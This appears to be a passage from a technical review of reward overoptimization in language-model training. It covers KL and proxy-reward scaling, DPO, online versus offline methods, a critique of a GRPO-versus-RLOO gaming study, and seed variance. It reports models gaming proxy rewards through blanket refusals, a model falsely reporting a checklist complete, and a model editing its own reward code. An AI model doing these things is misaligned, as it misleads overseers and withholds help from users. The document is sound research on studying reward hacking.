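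The paper also suggests why the curves turn down. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy score then adds half a point of gold score on average, so the average gold score never falls. For it to fall, the proxy must have a worse kind of error. For example, it may have learned from ordinary responses that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

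### KL or proxy reward on the horizontal axis

PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. Someone who compared them at a KL of 10 nats might conclude that PPO resists overoptimization, when it had only optimized less by that point.

The methods look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward. PPO at first needs a higher proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but its gold score later reaches a higher peak. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization across algorithms, although it works well within one.

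For some pairs of methods, there is a simple reason to expect agreement at equal proxy reward. Best-of-n looks only at the proxy scores of the reference model's responses. Let $g(s)$ be the average true reward of the reference model's responses to a prompt that have proxy score $s$. Any method that only reweights those responses according to their scores has an average true reward of

$$J_{\text{true}} = \sum_s p(s)\, g(s),$$

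where $p(s)$ is how often the method returns a response with score $s$. Two such methods with the same distribution of proxy scores must have the same true reward. PPO is different because it changes the model's weights, and it can make one response more likely than another with the same score. Its true reward at a given proxy reward can therefore be lower or higher than reweighting would give, and Gao and colleagues saw both, at different stages.

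PPO's higher peak is a problem for the strength-only explanation. If two algorithms passed through the same series of true rewards as they optimized harder, changing the measure of strength would stretch or squeeze their curves sideways but leave the peaks at the same height. A difference in peak height therefore can't come from the choice of horizontal axis, provided that both curves have turned down and the difference is larger than the noise. By this test, PPO and best-of-n follow similar but not identical paths.

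Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, using two algorithms that share an objective and both train the policy on fresh samples. They compared PPO with KLQ, which trains the model to predict the value of each possible next token and derives the policy from those predictions. They prove that KLQ's updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO. On summarization and dialogue, with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the two algorithms traced very similar frontiers of proxy reward against KL, as the strength-only explanation predicts. But a language-model judge preferred KLQ's responses at every penalty strength tested, which suggests that two policies can match on both KL and proxy reward and still differ in quality. This is a hint at most, because the judge saw only 32 prompts per dataset, which gives each win rate a standard error of about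 9 percentage points.

### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several strengths of KL penalty. With a stronger penalty, the policy and its gold score stopped changing sooner. But at any given KL, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the unpenalized run early.

This is some of the best evidence for the strength-only explanation, because it holds even though runs with different penalties have different objectives. If two such runs continued past the peak for the same number of steps, the one with the stronger penalty would have the higher gold score, but an earlier checkpoint of the other run would have scored just as high.

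At a given KL, the penalized runs had a higher proxy score than the unpenalized runs but no higher gold score, so the gap between proxy and gold was larger. Matching the runs on proxy reward would therefore be misleading. The penalized run reaches any given proxy score at a lower KL, so it would look worse before the gold score peaks and better afterward, even though both runs lie on the same curve of gold score against KL. KL is the better common scale for these runs, although proxy reward is better for comparing PPO with best-of-n.

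Gao and colleagues warn that the early-stopping result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They used one environment and mostly default PPO settings. They also found that PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though they couldn't explain why. Other ways of constraining the policy may work better. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from periodically resetting the reference model than from a fixed or gradually weakened KL penalty.

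The RL formula also predicts that some changes to training would do more than stop it early. Suppose developers collect new labels and retrain the reward model $k$ times, and the policy covers a distance of $d/k$ in each round. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

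The extra term, $\beta d \log k$, is a gain at the same total distance. With the invented RL coefficients above, four rounds would add about 2.0 to the peak score of 1.5. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but didn't test it, and it must fail for large enough $k$. If it is roughly right, a method that refreshes its reward model has an advantage over one that doesn't that no choice of checkpoint would remove.

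### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO and similar methods overoptimize even though they have no separate reward model to exploit.

They compared three methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, which all work with the same quantity. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, let

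$$m = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ is again the setting that holds the policy near the reference model. This margin measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the preferred response. DPO's loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, so the incentive to push further never quite disappears. SLiC's loss is $\max(0, 1-m)$, which stops rewarding growth once $m$ reaches 1. IPO's loss is $(m-1)^2$, which penalizes overshooting.

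The experiment used seven values of $\beta$ and models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, all trained to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones on 256 held-out posts, and the model's win rate replaced the gold score. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Many runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

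IPO seemed less prone to overoptimization, but it also tended to end at a lower KL for the same $\beta$, so part of its advantage probably just reflects weaker optimization. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences between the methods could be noise.

The formula Gao and colleagues used for RL fitted these curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, which they had used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. We can therefore tell little from a curve's shape about which kind of algorithm produced it.

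The decline may still have different causes in PPO and DPO. PPO has to find responses that a reward model overrates, whereas DPO can drift towards responses that nothing has evaluated. This is because DPO's loss depends only on responses in the dataset, and a finite dataset covers a tiny fraction of what a model can write. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, where one person prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has rated the third. DPO's loss is at its minimum if the policy splits its probability equally between the first two, but also, in the limit, if the policy almost always gives the third. In a small simulated task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

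Correcting for length partly tests whether the method can change the trade-off itself. DPO tends to produce longer and longer responses because people often prefer longer ones, so the researchers tried to limit this way of gaming the preferences by adding a length correction to the loss of a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction changed the frontier of win rate against KL, which early stopping couldn't have done. The corrected model had higher length-adjusted win rates than the standard one, except at low KL, where it did worse. It still overoptimized, possibly more than the standard model.

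Model size also affected overoptimization. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL at the same $\beta$ and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that true reward peaked at nearly the same KL for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The results probably differ because Gao and colleagues kept the reward model fixed when they changed the policy. In DPO the policy acts as its own reward model, so a smaller policy is also a worse reward model.

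### Online against offline training at equal KL

DPO differs from PPO in both its loss and the source of its training responses. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) varied only the source. They trained 770-million-parameter policies with the IPO loss, either offline on a fixed set of response pairs or online on new pairs sampled from the current policy. A proxy preference model chose the winner of each online pair.

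An 11-billion-parameter gold model labeled the fixed pairs, and the proxy model learned from the same labels, so neither version had extra information about the true preferences. The gold model also judged the final policies by comparing their responses with those of a fixed strong policy on 2,048 prompts. The four datasets covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat.

Both versions overoptimized, but at equal KL the online version generally had the higher win rate. Its peak win rate was also higher on all four datasets, by more for summarization and helpfulness than for harmlessness and chat.

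The objection to KL as a common scale applies here, since Tang and colleagues used it in the way Gao and colleagues advise against. But that objection can't explain why the online version reached higher peaks, and unequal tuning can't easily explain it either. The online version ran with one group of settings, which earlier work had tuned on the summarization task, while the offline results pooled runs with several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths. Taking the best of more runs should favor the offline version.

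In a further experiment, Tang and colleagues saved every response pair from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and trained an offline policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. When they shuffled the pairs, the policy did little better than the ordinary offline one on most datasets, although it had seen the same responses and labels as the online policy. The important factor seems to be that the policy learns from responses similar to those it currently produces. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, and on the chat dataset even full shuffling did little harm.

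The result changed when the policy was simply trained to imitate the better response of each pair. Online training still did better than offline training on most datasets, but training on the shuffled data now did about as well as the online run. On the chat dataset, offline training was as good as online training or slightly better. Using larger policies, of up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between online and offline IPO but did not close it. So the advantage of online training is not a fixed amount that one could subtract from any comparison.

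A lower peak also doesn't prove that offline training exploits flaws in the preferences more. The offline policies learned to identify the better response in a pair with 60 to 70% accuracy, yet they wrote worse responses. Their probability of writing the preferred responses fell more during training than the online policies' did. These results look more like damage to the model's writing than exploitation of flaws in the preferences.

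*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) found that adding new rounds of online data to DPO gave a higher gold reward at the same KL, even compared with offline DPO that used more data than the first online round.

But in the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues had found that DPO, an offline method, reached a higher true reward than PPO at every KL. They compared 22 runs of several methods on a sentiment task, and DPO stayed ahead even when PPO trained on the true reward. A policy can't game the true reward, so gaming can't explain that gap. Both methods share an objective whose optimal solution gives the highest possible reward at each KL, so PPO must have optimized poorly. A gap at equal KL can therefore reflect how well someone implemented and tuned an algorithm, even when the reward has no flaw to exploit.

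### A limit set by the preference data

Part of the trade-off may not depend on the algorithm at all. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the true reward that any method can gain from $M$ preference comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats. The gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

Their model treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy within $K$ nats of the reference model can then gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however well it chooses. The data set another limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and a policy has no information about the rest. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above the average, so the gain can't exceed that figure for the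 responses that the data cover. If only a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the two limits combine into

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

They also construct a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor of this limit.

A KL budget much larger than $\log(pM)$ therefore adds no benefit and risks overoptimization. With 300,000 comparisons and $p$ = 1%, the useful budget would be about 8 or 9 nats. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

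Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the law that concerns data. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the fit for this proxy doesn't show whether the square root is needed, though results from the larger proxies favored including it.

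They repeated the test with exponential tilting, which weights each response by $e^{\beta \hat{r}}$, where $\hat{r}$ is its proxy score. With a KL penalty, PPO and RLOO both optimize toward the resulting distribution. The law fitted nearly as well, explaining 99.1% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and the two procedures differed by at most one percentage point in every setting.

That agreement is close to guaranteed, so it gives little support to the strength-only explanation. Best-of-n and tilting both reweight the reference model's responses by proxy score, so by the earlier argument, they can differ in true reward only through their distributions of proxy scores. A similar quality of fit also doesn't mean that the gains were equal. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies and leave that test to future work.

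The upper limit applies to every policy that learns from the comparisons, but one algorithm can come closer to it than another, as apparently happened with Tang and colleagues' online and offline versions, which used the same preference labels. Whether the strength-only explanation holds seems to depend largely on where the training responses come from. It works well for PPO with different KL penalties. It is a poor default for comparing PPO with DPO, because PPO trains on its own current responses and DPO trains on a fixed set. GRPO and RLOO both train on their own fresh samples, so a large safety gap between them at equal strength would be surprising.

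## Is GRPO safer than RLOO? A published claim examined

The safety gap that Yao and colleagues found between GRPO and RLOO probably arose because RLOO had optimized harder by the end of training. We can partly check this from the published settings by working out what each algorithm does with the same rewards.

### The experiment

Yao and colleagues trained open Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on 18,000 examples. They then ran each RL algorithm for two passes through 500 prompts, some harmless and some risky, sampling eight responses per prompt on each pass. Each RL run was therefore short, with 8,000 responses in total.

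The reward function gave +5 for the phrase "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" and −1 for everything else. According to an appendix, a response that contained "sorry" or "cannot" without the exact phrase earned +1 instead, and every response lost half a point for every five words over 15. A 100-word answer without either word would therefore score −9.5, so a model could gain more by shortening its answers than by then learning the phrase. The reward function received no information about whether a prompt was harmless or risky.

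A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the trained models' responses to 500 evaluation questions. It counted needless refusals, canned refusals and generic answers as gaming, but was instructed not to count correct refusals of risky requests. Gaming rates varied little with model size for GRPO (48 to 53%) and RLOO (67 to 68%), but DAPO's fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion.

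With 500 questions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so a gap of less than about 6 points could easily be chance. (All the models answered the same questions, which probably makes the true error somewhat smaller.)

| Comparison | Gap (percentage points) | Larger than sampling error? |
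|---|---|---|
| RLOO and GRPO, any size | 14 to 20 | Yes |
| DAPO and GRPO, 2 billion parameters | 14 to 19 | Yes |
| DAPO at 2 billion and at 4 billion | 18.7 | Yes |
| DAPO at 4 billion and at 8 billion | 3.0 | No |
| DAPO and GRPO, 8 billion parameters | 2.5 to 7.5 | Unclear |

Chance in the selection of questions therefore doesn't explain the difference between RLOO and GRPO. Randomness in training might still explain part of it, because Yao and colleagues don't report repeating the training with different seeds. The algorithms also differ less clearly on a second measure, in which the judge compared each trained model's responses with those of the model before RL. It rated 62 to 75% of GRPO's responses as worse, and 62 to 85% of RLOO's.

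### Equal training time, unequal progress

All three algorithms used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, a KL coefficient of 0.04 and the same number of passes through the data, so the comparison matches them on training time. Yao and colleagues don't report any separate tuning for each algorithm, the KL divergence that each run reached, or gaming rates at equal proxy reward.

In the paper's plot of proxy reward for the smallest model, reward rose fastest with RLOO, then DAPO, then GRPO. RLOO and DAPO also ended with the highest gaming rates at that size, as we would expect if gaming depended only on how hard each algorithm optimizes.

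The reward makes the problem worse because a policy can't earn it by being helpful. In most tasks, a policy can raise its score either by doing the task or by gaming the reward, and a safer algorithm might favor doing the task. Here, a helpful answer to a harmless question always scores −1 or less, unless it happens to contain one of the refusal words. Learning this task well means refusing everything, so an algorithm that learns it badly will look robust.

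At equal proxy reward, two policies could differ in safety only in which questions they refuse. Suppose a third of the questions are risky and each policy gives the exact phrase half the time. One refuses all the risky questions and a quarter of the harmless ones, so the judge would class about 17% of its responses as gaming. The other refuses at random, and its rate would be about 33%. The first policy is safer, although both earn about the same reward. The published rates can't show whether GRPO's refusals were better targeted, because they come from the ends of runs that had probably earned different amounts of reward.

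RLOO's gaming rate may even be as high as this test allows. If a policy refused every question, the judge should count only the refusals of harmless questions as gaming, so the rate would be close to the share of harmless questions. Yao and colleagues don't give that share for this test, but it was 75% in another of their evaluation sets. RLOO's rate barely changes with model size, and DAPO's rate for the smallest model is almost identical, so all four runs may have ended up giving the refusal phrase to every question. The smallest RLOO model fits this explanation less well, because the judge scored only 79.5% of its responses to harmless questions as worse than before RL. If it refused every question, the model before RL must have done no better than a blanket refusal on the other fifth.

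### The same rewards under two update rules

The reason that Yao and colleagues give for the difference, that GRPO dilutes an extreme reward and RLOO doesn't, can be checked by hand.

Both algorithms turn rewards into advantages, which set how strongly training encourages or discourages each response. Let $R_i$ be the reward of response $i$ in a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, with mean $\bar{R}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The advantages are

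$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}, \qquad A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(R_i - \bar{R}).$$

Lambert points out that GRPO without the division by $\sigma$ gives the same advantages as RLOO, up to a constant factor. The second form of the RLOO advantage shows this.

Take a group of eight in which one response hits the exact phrase and earns +5, while the other seven earn −1. The mean is −0.25, so the successful response is 5.25 above it and the others are 0.75 below. The standard deviation is

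$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{5.25^2 + 7 \times 0.75^2}{8}} \approx 1.98.$$

GRPO's advantages are therefore $5.25/1.98 \approx 2.65$ for the phrase and $-0.75/1.98 \approx -0.38$ for each of the others. RLOO compares the phrase with the average of the other seven, which gives $5 - (-1) = 6.00$, and the others get −0.86. Every RLOO advantage is 2.27 times its GRPO counterpart. Both algorithms push the policy in the same direction, and RLOO pushes harder. (Some software divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation, in which case the factor is 2.42.)

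The claim about dilution is narrowly correct. If the phrase earned +500 instead of +5, GRPO's advantages would still be 2.65 and −0.38, because the standard deviation would grow in proportion. RLOO's advantage for the phrase would be 501.

### What the optimizer cancels

A push 2.27 times as strong doesn't necessarily make the model learn 2.27 times as fast. Yao and colleagues wrote their rewards as plug-ins for swift, an open-source training framework from ModelScope. ModelScope's *Command line parameters* lists AdamW, a variant of Adam, as swift's default optimizer, and nothing in the published settings suggests that the runs used a different one.

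Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and moves the weight in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second. If every gradient becomes 2.27 times as large, the numerator and denominator both grow by that factor, so the step stays the same. The framework also shrinks any gradient whose overall size exceeds 1 before Adam receives it, which further reduces differences in scale.

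However, Adam can cancel only a factor that is the same for every group, and the ratio between RLOO and GRPO changes from group to group.

| Group of eight responses | GRPO: higher and lower advantage | RLOO: higher and lower advantage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact phrase, seven at −1 | 2.65, −0.38 | 6.00, −0.86 | 2.27 |
| Four exact phrases, four at −1 | 1.00, −1.00 | 3.43, −3.43 | 3.43 |
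| Seven exact phrases, one at −1 | 0.38, −2.65 | 0.86, −6.00 | 2.27 |
| One near miss at +1, seven at −1 | 2.65, −0.38 | 2.00, −0.29 | 0.76 |

Under GRPO, a group containing one near miss influences training as much as a group containing one exact phrase, whereas under RLOO the group with the exact phrase has three times as much influence. Adam doesn't remove this difference, because a single update averages over several groups and the optimizer can't rescale them separately. RLOO also gives evenly split groups about 1.5 times as much relative weight as GRPO does.

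The mechanism that Yao and colleagues propose has some merit. RLOO concentrates its updates on the prompts where the biggest rewards are at stake, and in this task those are the prompts where the policy has begun to produce the phrase. This is a reason to expect RLOO to learn the phrase sooner, but not to expect it to game more than GRPO at the same level of reward.

The same weighting could make RLOO safer than GRPO under a different reward. If an honest success earned +5 and an exploit earned +1, RLOO would concentrate on the honest successes, whereas GRPO would reinforce a rare exploit as strongly as a rare success. The ranking in this experiment may depend heavily on the exploit having the largest reward.

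### The KL penalty

The same KL coefficient doesn't give GRPO and RLOO the same effective penalty. ModelScope's *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)* explains that GRPO applies the penalty after normalizing the rewards, while RLOO applies it before computing the advantages. In the group with one exact phrase, GRPO shrinks the reward signal by a factor of 2.27 relative to RLOO but leaves the penalty at full size. A coefficient of 0.04 in GRPO is therefore roughly comparable to 0.09 in RLOO, or to 0.14 in the evenly split group. Adam can't cancel this difference, because it changes the balance between the reward and penalty parts of the same gradient. A stronger effective penalty would slow GRPO's collapse. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in PPO, it had much the same effect as stopping early.

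This comparison is only rough, because the penalties also have different forms. For each token, ModelScope's *GRPO* gives a penalty of

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi} - 1.$$

The derivative of GRPO's KL penalty with respect to $\log \pi$ is $1 - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$, which never exceeds 1. Once a token is 100 times as likely as it was in the reference model, this derivative is already 0.99, so the penalty's resistance to further increases can hardly grow. If RLOO estimates KL with the simple log ratio, it deducts $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ from the reward at that point, before multiplying by $\beta$, and the deduction keeps growing as the token becomes more likely. GRPO's penalty may therefore be stronger than RLOO's early in training but weaker after the policy has moved far from the reference model.

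Neither penalty was strong enough to prevent a collapse. The optimal policy under such a penalty weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. The exact phrase earns 6 points more than a typical short answer, so with $\beta = 0.04$ its odds against that answer would rise by a factor of $e^{150}$. Even with an effective coefficient of 0.14, the factor would be about $e^{43}$. The phrase is a short, ordinary refusal, so its probability under the reference model is almost certainly too high to offset that. With enough training, we would expect both algorithms to refuse nearly everything, so GRPO's rate of 48 to 53% probably describes a collapse still in progress.

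### Were the DAPO runs really DAPO?

DAPO complicates the advice to prefer GRPO because the ranking changes with model size. At 2 billion parameters, DAPO's gaming rate is about the same as RLOO's. At 8 billion, it is the lowest of the three, though the difference may be due to chance. Yao and colleagues compare this with similar ranking changes in task accuracy. They think DAPO's decoupled clipping protects large models because these models can keep their responses diverse under it.

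GRPO normally clips at the same limit in both directions, 20% up or down. ModelScope's *DAPO* explains that DAPO raises the upper limit to 28% to encourage exploration and keeps the lower one at 20%. A full DAPO run also replaces groups in which every response earned the same reward and ignores responses cut off for length.

The appendix to Yao and colleagues' paper lists only two settings specific to DAPO, a loss type called "dapo" and a single clip range of 0.2. The rest matched GRPO's. In the swift framework, the loss type changes only how training averages over tokens. DAPO's higher upper clipping limit and its other features each need their own setting and are off by default. The name of the clip setting is also odd, since the framework lists "cliprange" under PPO and calls the corresponding GRPO setting "epsilon".

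The limit may not have mattered. As ModelScope explains, clipping compares the current policy with the one that generated the responses. By default, the framework uses fresh responses for every update, so the two policies are identical and clipping does nothing. Unless the runs used settings that the appendix omits, decoupled clipping can't explain the results.

The remaining difference is how the loss is averaged. GRPO averages it within each response first, so every response has equal weight. The DAPO version, according to ModelScope's *Loss Types*, averages over all tokens together, so long responses count for more. In a group with one 10-token refusal phrase and seven 200-token answers, the phrase has one eighth of the total weight under GRPO but only 0.7% under DAPO. DAPO's averaging therefore shifts training away from encouraging the phrase and towards discouraging long answers. This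 could plausibly change how quickly a model collapses, although it's not obvious why it would speed up the collapse in the smallest model and not in the larger ones.

If this reading is right, the DAPO results are a reason for caution about the main comparison. At 2 billion parameters, the gap between DAPO and GRPO is about as large as that between RLOO and GRPO. Either a change in averaging was enough to produce the DAPO gap, or two nearly identical training runs ended up far apart by chance.

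### Measurements that would separate speed from resistance

The most direct test would be to keep training GRPO until it earned as much proxy reward as RLOO, and then compare their gaming rates. Better still, Yao and colleagues could plot the gaming rate against proxy reward for several checkpoints of each run. If the curves coincide, RLOO is only faster at raising the proxy reward. If GRPO's curve is lower, GRPO is somewhat resistant to gaming. With this reward, that resistance would have to come mainly from refusing the right questions, so the plot should show harmless and risky questions separately.

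Some of the missing data may already exist. The swift framework logs the average KL divergence from the reference model whenever the penalty is on, as well as the share of tokens affected by clipping. The KL figures would help show how far each run moved from the reference model, and the clipping figures would show whether clipping had any effect in the DAPO runs.

Finding out which part of the algorithm matters would also take little compute. The framework has separate settings for dividing by the standard deviation and for the position of the KL penalty, so four kinds of run would cover every combination.

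| | KL penalty in the loss | KL penalty in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Advantages divided by the standard deviation** | GRPO | Hybrid |
| **Advantages not divided** | Hybrid | RLOO |

If the division causes the difference, as Yao and colleagues propose, both versions that use it should collapse more slowly. If the position of the penalty causes it, the two versions with the penalty in the loss should behave alike, and RLOO with a larger KL coefficient might match GRPO.

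A fairer test of safety would use a reward that a policy can also earn without gaming it. Yao and colleagues built several such rewards for other experiments, but used only GRPO there. One rewards refusing risky requests and answering harmless ones, and an improved version adds points for overlap with a reference answer. With the smallest model, the improved version cut GRPO's gaming rate from 42.6% to 25.5%, a drop about as large as the gap between RLOO and GRPO in the stress test. Running RLOO on the same two rewards would show whether it still games more than GRPO when good answers can also score well.

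## How many training runs does a safety comparison need?

Two runs of the same algorithm on the same data produce different models if they use different seeds, which determine random choices such as the order of the prompts and which responses the policy samples. If those choices alone can move the gaming rate by 20 points, a 20-point gap between one GRPO run and one RLOO run is weak evidence about either algorithm. Yao and colleagues report no repeated runs.

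### Finding the exploit or missing it

Average reward usually depends on many small improvements across many prompts, so good and bad luck partly cancel out. Gaming can depend on a single discovery. Suppose a policy produces a certain exploit once in 10,000 responses on average. In a run of 7,000 responses, the exploit has about a 50% chance of appearing at all. Training may reinforce it until it dominates, but only if it appears. Runs with identical settings can therefore split into two groups, one where the exploit dominates and one where it never appears.

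Averaging the gaming rate across runs hides the split between runs that find the exploit and runs that don't. If half the runs find it and end up gaming 80% of the time, and the other half never game, the average is 40%, which matches none of the runs. The standard deviation between runs is also 40 percentage points.

Task performance often varies much less between runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports training 32-billion-parameter models to program, with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.5 points for the pass rate, but in one setting it was 1.3 points for the rate of failures from exceeding resource limits. The way a model fails may therefore vary more between seeds than its pass rate does, although these failures aren't gaming and three seeds give only a rough standard deviation.

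Suppose two identical algorithms each get three runs, and each run has a 50% chance of finding the exploit. The six runs have 64 equally likely outcomes. In 14 of them, or 22%, one algorithm finds the exploit in at least two more runs than the other.

| Hacking runs out of three, for each algorithm | Outcomes out of 64 |
|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 6 |
| 3 and 1 | 6 |
| 3 and 0 | 2 |

More than one in five such comparisons would therefore produce a striking result by chance. This is the worst case, in which each run has a 50% chance of finding the exploit. If that chance were 10%, about 4% of comparisons would produce a striking result.

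Matching the runs on optimization strength doesn't remove this problem, because one run may earn its proxy reward with the exploit while another run of the same algorithm earns the same reward without it. With only one run per algorithm, this variation between runs would look exactly like a difference in how the algorithms earn reward.

In the example above, a longer run of 30,000 responses would have a 95% chance of producing the exploit, so the seed would mostly determine when hacking starts rather than whether it does. To measure how much that timing varies, Deng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model ten times under each of eight training recipes, then repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median onset times differed by 24% on average. The average was 27% without the low-learning-rate recipe, whose runs apparently never reached the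 hacking threshold, and 45% for the recipe whose timing varied most.

Rankings based on five runs per recipe were also imperfect, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two groups. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model predicted the held-out runs better, with an average error of 11% and a rank correlation of 0.85. Simulation may therefore become a low-compute way to choose which recipes to give more real runs, although Deng and colleagues have tested it only on programming tasks with known loopholes.

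### One algorithm that looked like two

Researchers ran into this problem with simulated robots before they applied RL widely to language models. In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) ran TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, ten times on each of two tasks, using the best settings they had found and changing only the seed. They then randomly split each set of ten runs into two groups of five. On Half-Cheetah, the two groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). On Hopper, the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.18).

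*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports the same Half-Cheetah result. The statistics are identical and the papers share several authors, so they apparently describe a single experiment.

The p-value also looks too small. A valid test would give a value this low for only about one random split in 600, so either the split was very unlucky or the test understated the noise. The value may be this low partly because the test covered the whole training curve instead of just the final scores.

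Some common practices made the noise more misleading. Islam and colleagues point to published code that searches for the best random seed. Henderson and colleagues cite papers that reported only the best few of several runs, or averaged fewer than five runs.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, repeated the demonstration with a different algorithm, DDPG. They compared two sets of five runs of the same code on Half-Cheetah, and a standard test for a difference between the sets gave p = 0.031.

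Colas and colleagues examined how using too few runs can hide a real difference. They compared two versions of DDPG that explore differently. With five runs each, the average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.1). They calculated that if the true gap were this large, a comparison with five runs of each version would miss it 51% of the time, and one with ten runs would miss it 19% of the time. With ten runs each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

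These calculations need an estimate of the standard deviation between runs, and an estimate from only a few runs is unreliable. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a comparison needs 17 runs per algorithm, but a pilot study with 5 runs could by chance suggest that 7 are enough. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which few language-model researchers could afford.

Colas and colleagues also checked how often tests raise false alarms by repeatedly splitting 42 runs of one algorithm into two groups. With five runs per group, the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, found a difference about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Welch's t-test came closer to 5%, and they suggest that its remaining excess may arise because the results seemed to form two clusters. Measurements of gaming may well form two clusters too, so standard tests could also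 raise somewhat too many false alarms there.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) proposes ways to draw more reliable conclusions from a handful of runs. It recommends reporting intervals instead of single averages, and summarizing scores with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, so that one extreme result doesn't decide a comparison of performance.

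In a safety comparison, the outliers may be the important results. Suppose two of eight runs game the task 80% of the time and the other six never do. The mean is 20%, but the interquartile mean is zero because it discards those two runs. A safety comparison should therefore show the result of every run, or at least count how many runs found an exploit.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly extra training runs narrow the uncertainty when safety is measured numerically. The study trained seven safe-RL algorithms and ordinary PPO on eight simulated tasks, with 20 seeds each. Policies earned reward for moving or reaching goals and incurred a cost for unsafe events such as hitting hazards. Averaged over algorithms, tasks and both reward and cost, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With ten seeds,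 it ranged from about ±5% on the easiest tasks to ±30% on the hardest.

On two of the tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to agree. The same thing can happen with gaming. If half of all runs find an exploit, there is a 25% chance that three runs will all find it or all miss it, and the results will then seem to have almost no noise.

### Reward tampering in two runs out of three

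In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues compared two ways of generating data for expert iteration. They trained gpt-4o-mini on a series of tasks it could complete only by gaming, starting with agreeing with a user's philosophical views and ending with falsely reporting that a checklist was complete. They then tested whether the model would edit the code that computes its own reward, which they had never trained it to do.

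The model had one attempt at each prompt in the standard version and up to five in the reflection version, where it saw its reward and reflected on how to improve between attempts. Both versions had the same output-token budget, and the researchers ran each three times. The model tampered with its reward, though very rarely, in two of the three reflection runs and in none of the standard runs.

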